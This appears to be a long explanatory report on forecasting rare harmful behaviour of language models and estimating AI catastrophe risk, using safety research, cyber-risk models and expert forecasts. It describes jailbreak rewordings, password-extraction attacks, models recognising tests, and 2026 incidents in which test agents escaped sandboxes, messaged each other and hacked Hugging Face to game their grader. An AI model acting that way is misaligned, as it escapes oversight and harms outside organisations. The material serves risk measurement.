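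$$p(x) = P(\text{output shows the behavior} \mid \text{query } x).$$

The probability that a query produces a harmful output measures how close the query came to causing harm even when nothing happened, as time to collision does in traffic. The simplest way to estimate this probability is to send the same query many times and count how often the harmful output appears.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often five safety-trained models give harmful answers to 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

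### Extending the line

Much of the risk once a model is in use comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries gives some idea of Q(100) and Q(1,000), but a developer expecting a million queries needs to know Q(1,000,000).

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, which traffic engineers apply to close calls, gives some reason to expect a straight line among the highest scores:

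$$\ln P(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b,$$

where a is negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the probability on the left to 1/n and solving gives the forecast:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad Q(n) = \exp\!\left(-e^{-\psi_n}\right).$$

This means that −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. In the invented example below, the factor is 0.7, and a test of 1,000 queries supplies the first two rows:

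| Number of queries n | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 1 in 490 million |
| 1,000 | 14 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 100,000 | 6.9 | 1 in 950 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 1 in 120 |

In the test, even the riskiest query would almost never produce the behavior, but the riskiest of a million queries would produce it about once in 120 tries. However, ten scores don't determine the factor very precisely. If the factor were 0.6 or 0.8 from the second row on, the estimate for a million queries would be 1 in 21 or 1 in 1,300, respectively.

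The same line gives the share of queries above any chosen threshold. It also gives the chance of at least one bad output when each query gets one answer:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

The chance of at least one bad output can be high even if no single query is likely to produce one. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad output, the chance of getting at least one is 63%.

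### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested whether Claude models would reveal how to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They had another model write 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with larger sets. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten (the log-normal method). The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is tenfold:

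| Quantity forecast | Line through top ten scores | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one bad output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is about fiftyfold, but a minority of very poor forecasts raised the average. For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, and 86% were when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. Forecasts from the line were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

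The second set of tests covered misaligned actions, such as a model seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that prepare a model for a particular job, and asked the model to choose between two actions. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* reports that its forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad action were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. These averages include questions on which testing had already found a prompt that made the bad action the more likely choice. On the remaining questions, where a developer would need a forecast, the average errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively.

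Most of these checks compared forecasts with probabilities that the researchers calculated for larger sets of queries, rather than with observed outputs. They usually calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. A smaller experiment was validation in the ordinary sense, because it compared forecasts from small samples with rare outputs that did occur in larger ones. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 outputs for each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing a telltale keyword. The average error in the highest elicitation probability was 0.17.

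The forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, while a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would span six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold that far, but nobody has checked. In a related experiment, they found that the forecasts were too high and that the error grew the further the forecasts extended.

### When the line fails

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts labeled toxic in a public dataset. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in one of the worse cases.

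The method assumes that the line stays straight and that the test contains the kinds of query that will be riskiest in use. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which the second assumption usually fails. They told a model to keep a password secret, then tried to extract it with ordinary tricks and a few optimized attacks. The optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. Fitting the line differently cannot fix this, because the ordinary tricks carry little information about the optimized attacks.

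Schwarzer and Niekum therefore retrained the model to make its riskiest outputs easier to forecast. In the password example, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold. A gentler version of the retraining cut it about threefold on the toxic prompts. As with the heart drugs in CAST, the indicator could improve without the harm going away. The password score covered only the first token of the reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies and found 388 leaks before the retraining and none after.

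### Making rare outputs common

Estimating a tiny elicitation probability by repetition is expensive. Angell and colleagues instead used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then gave each answer a weight to correct for the alteration. If p is the original model's probability for an answer x and q the altered model's, the estimate from k answers is

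$$\hat p_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers 30% of the time, and each is a thousand times less likely from the original. The original's rate is then 0.3 × 0.001, or 3 in 10,000. Five hundred samples would yield about 150 harmful answers from the altered model, but probably none from the original. In their experiments, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

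The altered model has to produce all the main kinds of harmful answer that the original would. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the altered model almost never gives a particular answer, that answer gets an enormous weight when it does appear, so the estimate is usually too low and sometimes far too high. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) avoids altering the model. It compares partly written answers and draws more samples from those that seem to be heading toward the rare outcome.

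### Estimating risk from a model's internals

Importance sampling still has to find some harmful outputs to estimate how likely they are. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (Alignment Research Center, 2024) proposes estimating that probability without finding any. The center was particularly worried about a model that behaves well whenever its input looks like a test. Such a model might produce harmful outputs too rarely for testers to see one, but its internal workings might still show that it could act harmfully.

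In ARC's simplest example, an output is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all strongly active at once. If each is active on 1 input in 100, and they are independent, the probability is

$$\left(\frac{1}{100}\right)^{20} = 10^{-40}.$$

No feasible amount of testing would find such an input. But the calculation assumes that the features activate independently, just as the calculation for backup generators assumes that they fail independently. If the same inputs activate all 20 features, the probability could be as high as 1 in 100. ARC's more general approach describes the inputs as a probability distribution and calculates how each layer of the network changes that distribution. The last step is a detector that flags catastrophic outputs.

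ARC's first experiments used much simpler events. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimated how often a given token would be the highest-ranked output of small models with one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion, by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

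The better of the two internal methods split the model's activity on each input into two uncorrelated parts, then paired every first part with every second part. It assumed the parts were independent, and so turned 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare token, did better than both.

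That ranking depended partly on the scoring. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods without that adjustment. The search methods often estimated zero for the rarest tokens, while ARC's internal method tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's new internal method was less biased, but ARC's did better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, as a developer worried about catastrophes might.

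Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC (2026) estimated the probabilities of rare outputs more accurately than sampling, without running the network, though only for untrained networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, they calculated how the distribution of activity changes from layer to layer. With the computing power needed for about 5,700 samples, they estimated probabilities near 1 in 600,000 to within 30%. That many samples would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

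Training creates structure that these calculations don't account for. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and trained networks to the much harder next step. In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), the center's new executive director gave it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes human researchers. Nobody can yet use a leading model's internals to calculate even how often it will solve simple math problems.

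### Forecasts checked against real use

Developers can check forecasts of more common misbehavior after a model's release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, had the new model write the next reply, and used an automated grader to count 20 kinds of misbehavior. After release, they counted the same kinds of misbehavior in real conversations with the new model.

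Across three releases, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, and most were within a factor of two to five. Part of that correlation arises because some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model. But among the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed by at least half, the forecasts were more accurate than that assumption for 8. The worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, while the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. This error arose mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the real environment closely enough.

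This method can't replace a forecast of rare outputs. As Williams and colleagues point out, a million simulated conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.

### Attackers, new uses and models that recognize tests

Jones and colleagues assumed that users' queries would come from the same distribution as the testers' queries, but an attacker who gets a refusal will try something else. Angell and colleagues had a model reword harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of a harmful answer was 1.4 in 10 million with the original wording and 1.4 in 1,000 with the most effective rewording. An attacker who repeated the original would need about 7 million tries on average, while one who tried each of the 25 versions 1,000 times, or 25,000 tries in all, would have at least a 75%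 chance of success.

Ordinary use also changes, but slowly enough between similar models that old conversations remain informative. Williams and colleagues calculated that with a perfect simulation of the environment, their largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. They caution that this result may not hold for a new model that can suddenly do much more, because old conversations might contain no requests that use the new abilities.

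A model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test would distort the forecast, because all the scores would come from its behavior in tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of standard test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. In alignment tests, the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1% to 27% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. The rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. Replaying real conversations therefore removes many of the clues that reveal a test, but it covers only situations that earlier users have already created.

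### From a bad output to a catastrophe

Even a perfect forecast of harmful outputs covers only one step in the causal chain leading to a catastrophe. A language model that gives dangerous instructions 1,000 times a year would cause, on average, one catastrophe every 1,000 years if each instance had a 1 in a million chance of leading to one, and one every year if the chance were 1 in 1,000. That chance depends on who asked, whether the instructions were correct, what else the person needed and whether anyone intervened, none of which appears in the model's output.

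The outputs in these studies are also a mixed group, like the injuries at Texas City, so a lower count needn't mean a lower risk of catastrophe. A reply may contain a keyword but give instructions that don't work, and a model that picks the power-seeking answer to a two-option question may not act that way when it controls real tools.

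## AI-enabled cyberattacks: expert judgement in place of outcome data

Dangerous instructions from a language model do harm only if somebody uses them successfully. In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models that whole path for cyberattacks, from an AI system's score on hacking tests to dollars of damage a year. Cybercrime is common enough that some of the numbers could come from real records, but no data connect a test score to damage, so the paper relies on expert judgement for that part.

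### From a test score to annual damage

The models cover nine attacks by increasingly capable attackers:

| Attacker | Attacks |
|---|---|
| A lone amateur | Phishing emails that divert a small company's invoice payments |
| One to three criminals | Stealing data with bought passwords; stealing passwords to sell |
| A criminal group of about ten | Overloading a company's website; ransomware against a small company; ransomware against a large one |
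| A state hacking unit | Sabotaging a regional electricity company; sabotaging a much larger one |
| A leading state's top hacking unit | Stealing designs from a weapons maker |

Each model has the same four factors:

$$\text{annual damage} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}.$$

An attack has several steps and succeeds only if every step does, so its probability of success is the product of the step probabilities, as in the causal models of nuclear plants. The modellers first estimated a baseline in which attackers get no useful help from AI. They used police and industry reports where they could and reasoned guesses elsewhere, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each model.

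Two sets of tests serve as key risk indicators for AI. Cybench consists of about 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench of about 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people for finding them. Experts gave a best guess and a range for each factor in the risk model, assuming attackers could freely use an AI system that can solve a particular task and every easier one. A simulation then picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. Repeating this many thousands of times gives a distribution of annual damage.

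However, AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result available to the modellers came from an OpenAI system that had solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, so the model treats the system as able to solve those 14 and nothing harder, although it had solved only two of them.

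The tests are also a poor match for some of the factors. Neither measures the ability to persuade or deceive people. Murray and colleagues use Cybench scores to predict the size of ransoms, though they acknowledge that ransom size probably has little to do with either test.

### Ransomware against a small company

In the scenario with the most published detail, a group of about ten criminals breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in software exposed to the internet. They copy its data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom.

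The modellers estimated that about 700 individuals and groups worldwide rent ransomware from its developers, and that about 200 of these are groups of the right size. They assumed that 40% of the groups attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws. That leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

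For attempts per group they had three estimates. The group's working hours suggested 150 a year, past successes suggested 350, and the income needed to keep the group together suggested 400. They chose 200. Multiplying the probabilities of the nine uncertain steps, from breaking in to encrypting the files, gives the chance that an attempt succeeds:

$$0.60 \times 0.50 \times 0.70 \times 0.85 \times 0.65 \times 0.90 \times 0.90 \times 0.85 \times 0.80 \approx 0.064.$$

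A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and $165,000 in ransom, since about 30% of victims pay and the average payment is about $550,000. The baseline is therefore

$$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$0.8\text{ million} \approx \$102\text{ million a year}.$$

Some of these inputs are inconsistent. The records of past attacks suggested three or four successes per person each year, or about 35 for a group of ten, but the model's 200 attempts at a 6.4% success rate give only 13.

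Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with real payments. The model implies about $20 million a year in ransoms for these ten groups, which have 100 people in total. If some 3,000 people worldwide carry out ransomware attacks and earn similar amounts, the total would be about $600 million. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. The agreement is encouraging, but the modellers estimated the 3,000 figure themselves.

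The table compares the baseline with two levels of AI. It multiplies the most likely values from simulated experts, language models that SaferAI told to answer as cybersecurity specialists. Steps they did not estimate keep their baseline values.

| | No AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 215 | 250 |
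| Chance of success | 6.4% | 10% | 13% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| Annual damage | $102 million | about $250 million | about $550 million |

The full simulation's most likely total for the best AI of October 2025 was $103 million, almost exactly the baseline. This doesn't mean that AI made no difference, because the simulated total has a long tail of high values, which puts its most likely value well below the product of the best guesses. The 90% range runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion, a factor of about 200.

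### Nine experts and their simulated colleagues

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for this scenario only. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They followed a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Between the two rounds, superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) led an online discussion of the experts' differences. Each expert had to supply 50 sets of estimates, covering ten factors with five test tasks each.

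The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their estimates of quantities also spread further apart as the test tasks got harder, while their estimates of probabilities did not. This may reflect real uncertainty about what more capable AI would allow, but it may also arise because a probability can't exceed 1, which limits how far apart estimates can be, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

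An expert who disagrees with everyone else has some reason to give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured whether experts with more unusual estimates gave wider ranges, using a correlation that would be 1 if the widest ranges always accompanied the most unusual estimates. It varied from 0.08 to 0.8 among the nine, with an average of 0.38. One expert estimated a factor with AI at a third of its baseline value, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty.

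The experts' estimates rose more steeply with the difficulty of BountyBench tasks than with the difficulty of Cybench tasks. BountyBench may be the better indicator, or its five tasks may cover a wider range of difficulty. The experts' answers can't show which explanation is right, because they reflect only how much the experts believe each indicator matters.

The simulated experts were instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five different professional backgrounds. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Such differences compound when the risk model multiplies its factors. If the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage were each 70% lower, the total would be 97% lower. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total damage than the simulated experts did,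 sometimes more than ten times as large.

The simulated experts also agreed with each other more closely than the human experts did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy when they all run on the same model. They sometimes predicted less damage from an AI system that could solve more tasks. The human experts' totals always rose with task difficulty, but these experts had seen all the tasks together and may have felt obliged to give rising answers.

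### More risk in seven of nine scenarios

The best AI of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for the amateur's phishing emails. Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. AI that could solve every test task raised the totals well above the 2025 level.

These results rest mainly on the simulated experts, who explained the two decreases by saying that current AI would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Part of the decrease may be a side effect of how they stated their uncertainty. For quantities, the models use a curve whose average is

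$$\frac{\text{lowest} + 4 \times \text{most likely} + \text{highest}}{6}.$$

Suppose the baseline number of attackers is most likely 10 but could be anything from 0 to 100, with an average of 23. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess at 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the average falls to 10. Expected damage then drops by more than half, although the expert did not predict that AI would reduce the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. The same effect could have hidden part of the increase in expected damage in other scenarios.

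Murray and colleagues "do not recommend making use of the exact numbers for decision-making". They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which attacks to defend against first. That is reasonable for large differences, but a ranking of scenarios also depends on the simulated experts making similar errors in each, and only one scenario has human estimates to compare with theirs.

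### Could real losses test the models?

Unlike reactor meltdowns, cybercrime causes losses every year. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) count the ability to check numerical predictions against such losses as an advantage. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly loss figures show no such increase, its makers know they should review it. SaferAI's published comparison with real losses, the check on ransom payments, tests the baseline and not the predicted effect of AI.

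National loss totals are too coarse to reveal a change in one kind of attack. Losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. An increase in losses from $102 million to $250 million for one kind of ransomware attack would add less than 1% to the 2025 total, even if every victim reported to the FBI.

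A fairer test would count ransomware attacks that began with a software flaw at a small company, and record what each one cost. Security companies collect some of this information, but their figures also change for reasons unrelated to AI. In the surveys that SaferAI used, the average cost of recovering from ransomware fell by almost half between 2024 and 2025. That change is much larger than the model's predicted effect of AI on the damage per attack, which is about 12%.

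The predictions also assume that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders don't respond. If losses stayed flat, the model might be wrong, attackers might have been slow to adopt AI, or better defences might have cancelled out AI's effect. Since the 90% range for this scenario spans a factor of 200, few results could contradict the prediction. A useful test would need a narrower prediction and data on how many attackers used AI and how often they succeeded compared with those who didn't.

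Other experts have made forecasts that are easier to score. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to forecast losses reported to the FBI. The median forecast for 2026 was $25 billion if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. The FBI's figure will show which number was closer, but nobody will know which forecast applied until the speed of AI progress is clear.

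### Calibrating experts on questions with answers

When experts disagree, an analyst can give more weight to those who have proved reliable on similar questions. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for this. The analyst mixes the questions of interest with others whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. For each question, the experts give their median estimate and their 5th and 95th percentiles.

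If an expert's uncertainty is realistic, 5% of the true answers should fall below the range, 45% between its lower end and the median, 45% between the median and the upper end, and 5% above the range. Write pᵢ for these expected shares and sᵢ for the shares that occur over N questions. Cooke's measure of the mismatch is

$$I = \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}.$$

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. For a reasonably large N, this is approximately the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2NI. Here are two hypothetical experts who answer 20 questions:

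| | Below the range | Lower half | Upper half | Above the range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | |
| Realistic expert | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Overconfident expert | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

Each expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by a second score that rewards narrow ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls below a chosen cutoff get no weight. In this example, the overconfident expert would have almost no influence, however narrow their ranges.

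SaferAI gave its nine experts equal weight. Its correlation test compared each expert with the group rather than with the truth, and as Murray and colleagues note, the whole group might be wrong. Analysts could have improved the baseline with Cooke's method by asking the experts how many small companies reported ransomware last year or what share of victims paid the ransom, then giving more weight to those whose ranges contained the answers.

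The estimated effect of AI is harder to calibrate because nobody knows the true answer to questions like "if an AI system can solve this task, how many more groups will attack?" An expert who knows last year's ransomware figures well may have no special insight into such questions. Trials in which people attempt attacks with and without AI could provide some answers for the simpler steps. Murray and colleagues point out that such trials are expensive, impossible for state espionage, and limited to AI systems that already exist.

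Twenty questions also provide little evidence of how well an expert estimates very small probabilities. They can be enough to identify an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time. But checking that events the expert gives a 1 in 1,000 chance really are that rare would take about 3,000 such forecasts, with none of the events occurring, by the rule of three.

### Asking for the probability of catastrophe

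Forecasters can also skip the causal model and estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The institute also reports the median forecasts of four leading AI models, which it launched on 11 September 2026. The table combines figures from its survey report and from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026):

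| Source of the forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The forecasts use the speed of AI development as a leading indicator. The forecast risk by 2050 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Checking this difference against outcomes would take about 15 catastrophes, even under favorable assumptions.

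The AI models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasting benchmark, which is one reason to take these forecasts seriously. However, the benchmark can score only questions whose outcomes are known, and none of those is about the death of a tenth of humanity. The models are also not independent of human opinion. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each one searches the web before answering and could find the experts' forecasts there. The automated forecasts have the advantage of running every week, so they can quickly show how an event changes the models' estimates.

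A third exercise seems to give far higher estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in a three-round Delphi study in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carry on as they are. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

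Most of the gap between 0.3% and 21.5% comes from different definitions of a catastrophe. In the Delphi study, it could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or an equally grave harm to society. The institute's panel also considered a smaller event, causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this event a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it does happen, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 15%, which is similar to the Delphi figures for individual risks.

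The Delphi figures are still hard to reconcile with one another. If the 24 risks were independent, 18 with a probability of 10% and six with a probability of 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 89%. The risks overlap, since a single cyberattack might count as several of them, but nobody asked the experts for the combined probability. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

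The choice of experts can matter as much as the definition. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group worried about AI put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while a skeptical group put it at 0.12%. The 22 participants then looked for the questions that would most change their minds if answered by 2030. This is a sensible approach because the answers can show which group understands the near future better, although they can't show directly whether 20% or 0.12% is right.

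### How many quiet questions it takes

Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier tournament in which forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%. By the same calculation as the zero-failure bound, showing at the 5% level that such forecasts are too high would require 99 comparable, independent questions, with none of the events occurring (0.97⁹⁹ is just under 0.05). The expert panel's 0.3% would require 998. Repeating the tournament's question 99 times would take 99 centuries. A forecaster could instead collect 99 different events with a 3% chance in the next year, but success in forecasting those would be evidence about extinction only if the same skill applies to both.

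Choosing between two forecasts is no easier. The panel's probability for the catastrophe by 2050 is 2%, and the AI models' is 6%. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, that result is only about 1.04 times as likely under the panel's forecast (0.98 to 0.94), which is almost no evidence. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in the panel's favor would take 72 successive 24-year periods without the catastrophe, or about 1,700 years.

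Forecasts that link a catastrophe to an indicator are hard to test because the catastrophe is so rare. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems. Developers can see at once whether a model passes the test, but even if the risk stayed constant, it would take about 200 years without such an epidemic to reject the 1.5% estimate.

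### Pricing imagined catastrophes

All these experts judged dangers that somebody had already described. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to identify and assess dangers that nobody has thought of yet. One team would write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes, and insurance underwriters, working separately, would estimate the probability and cost of each. Officials or company managers would combine the results, and the process would then start again with new stories.

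Carpenter and colleagues take their precedent from terrorism insurance. In 2024 the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive cesium and a light wind from the southwest. Insurers can estimate these losses because they know which buildings and workers they cover. But the government did not ask them to estimate how likely the attack was, which is the harder half of what Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to do.

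Their simplest model treats catastrophes as random events that occur at a rate λ per year, each with a loss Z. The expected loss over t years is then

$$\lambda \times t \times E[Z].$$

If a catastrophe would cost $50 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the fair annual premium is $50 million, before costs and profit. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the premium is $5 million. Underwriters who agree about the damage could therefore still differ tenfold on the price if they disagree about the probability.

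Insurers price common risks well partly because mistakes cost them money. A company that charges too little for car insurance finds out within a year or two. A company that charged $5 million for the $50 million risk would have a 90% chance of going a century without a claim, and without one it would look more successful than a competitor that charged the correct price.

Detailed stories may also distort the estimates, because each added detail makes a story less probable but can make it more convincing. Carpenter and colleagues expect detail to have the opposite effect, because a writer who has to spell out every cause may discover that a feared catastrophe is implausible. Keeping the writers and underwriters apart should help, though it doesn't give the underwriters any data. The estimate of total risk would also depend on how many stories the writers produced. If stories overlapped, the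 total would include the same danger twice, and the underwriters still couldn't price a catastrophe that nobody had imagined.

Carpenter and colleagues want better estimates more than they want insurance policies, so the underwriters might never have to sell cover at the prices they quote. Underwriters couldn't credibly offer cover for the largest catastrophes anyway, because no insurer could pay the claims after an event that killed a tenth of humanity. The premium for such an event would be another expert forecast with no money at stake.

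## AI agents that broke out of tests in 2026: incidents as intermediate outcomes

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that AI agents under test had got onto the internet and broken into other organizations' computers. Nobody can check a forecast of an AI catastrophe against past catastrophes, but these smaller, related harms might help predict loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes and nobody can stop them.

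### What happened and how it came to light

The largest incident happened at OpenAI during a test of how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. But in May, agents in training began leaving each other messages in a shared internal system, and some reached the internet. From 10 to 13 July, agents in the hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

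The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems. Outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents already had the answers to their test, but they expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained by cheating, so they wanted to learn how it worked. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing.

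Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. A security alert on 19 July prompted OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents the next day and told the public on 21 July.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which it disclosed in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A fourth came to light in August, when staff were gathering transcripts for METR. Other organizations made disclosures too:

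| Model | Consequence | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version (January) | Broke into outside systems | Anthropic found it in August |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's data | Anthropic's July review |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems | Anthropic's July review |
| Anthropic research model | Broke into a company's application, then stopped | Anthropic's July review |
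| Claude Mythos 5, in a separate government test | Took unauthorized actions on the internet | The UK AI Security Institute reported it on 4 August |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Broke into an outside service | Meta disclosed it on 5 August |

The four incidents Anthropic found and the one at Meta all happened in test environments from the same outside company, Irregular. Someone had left internet access open by mistake. NPR (2026) reported that Meta's model did not have to hack its way out.

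### Warnings before July

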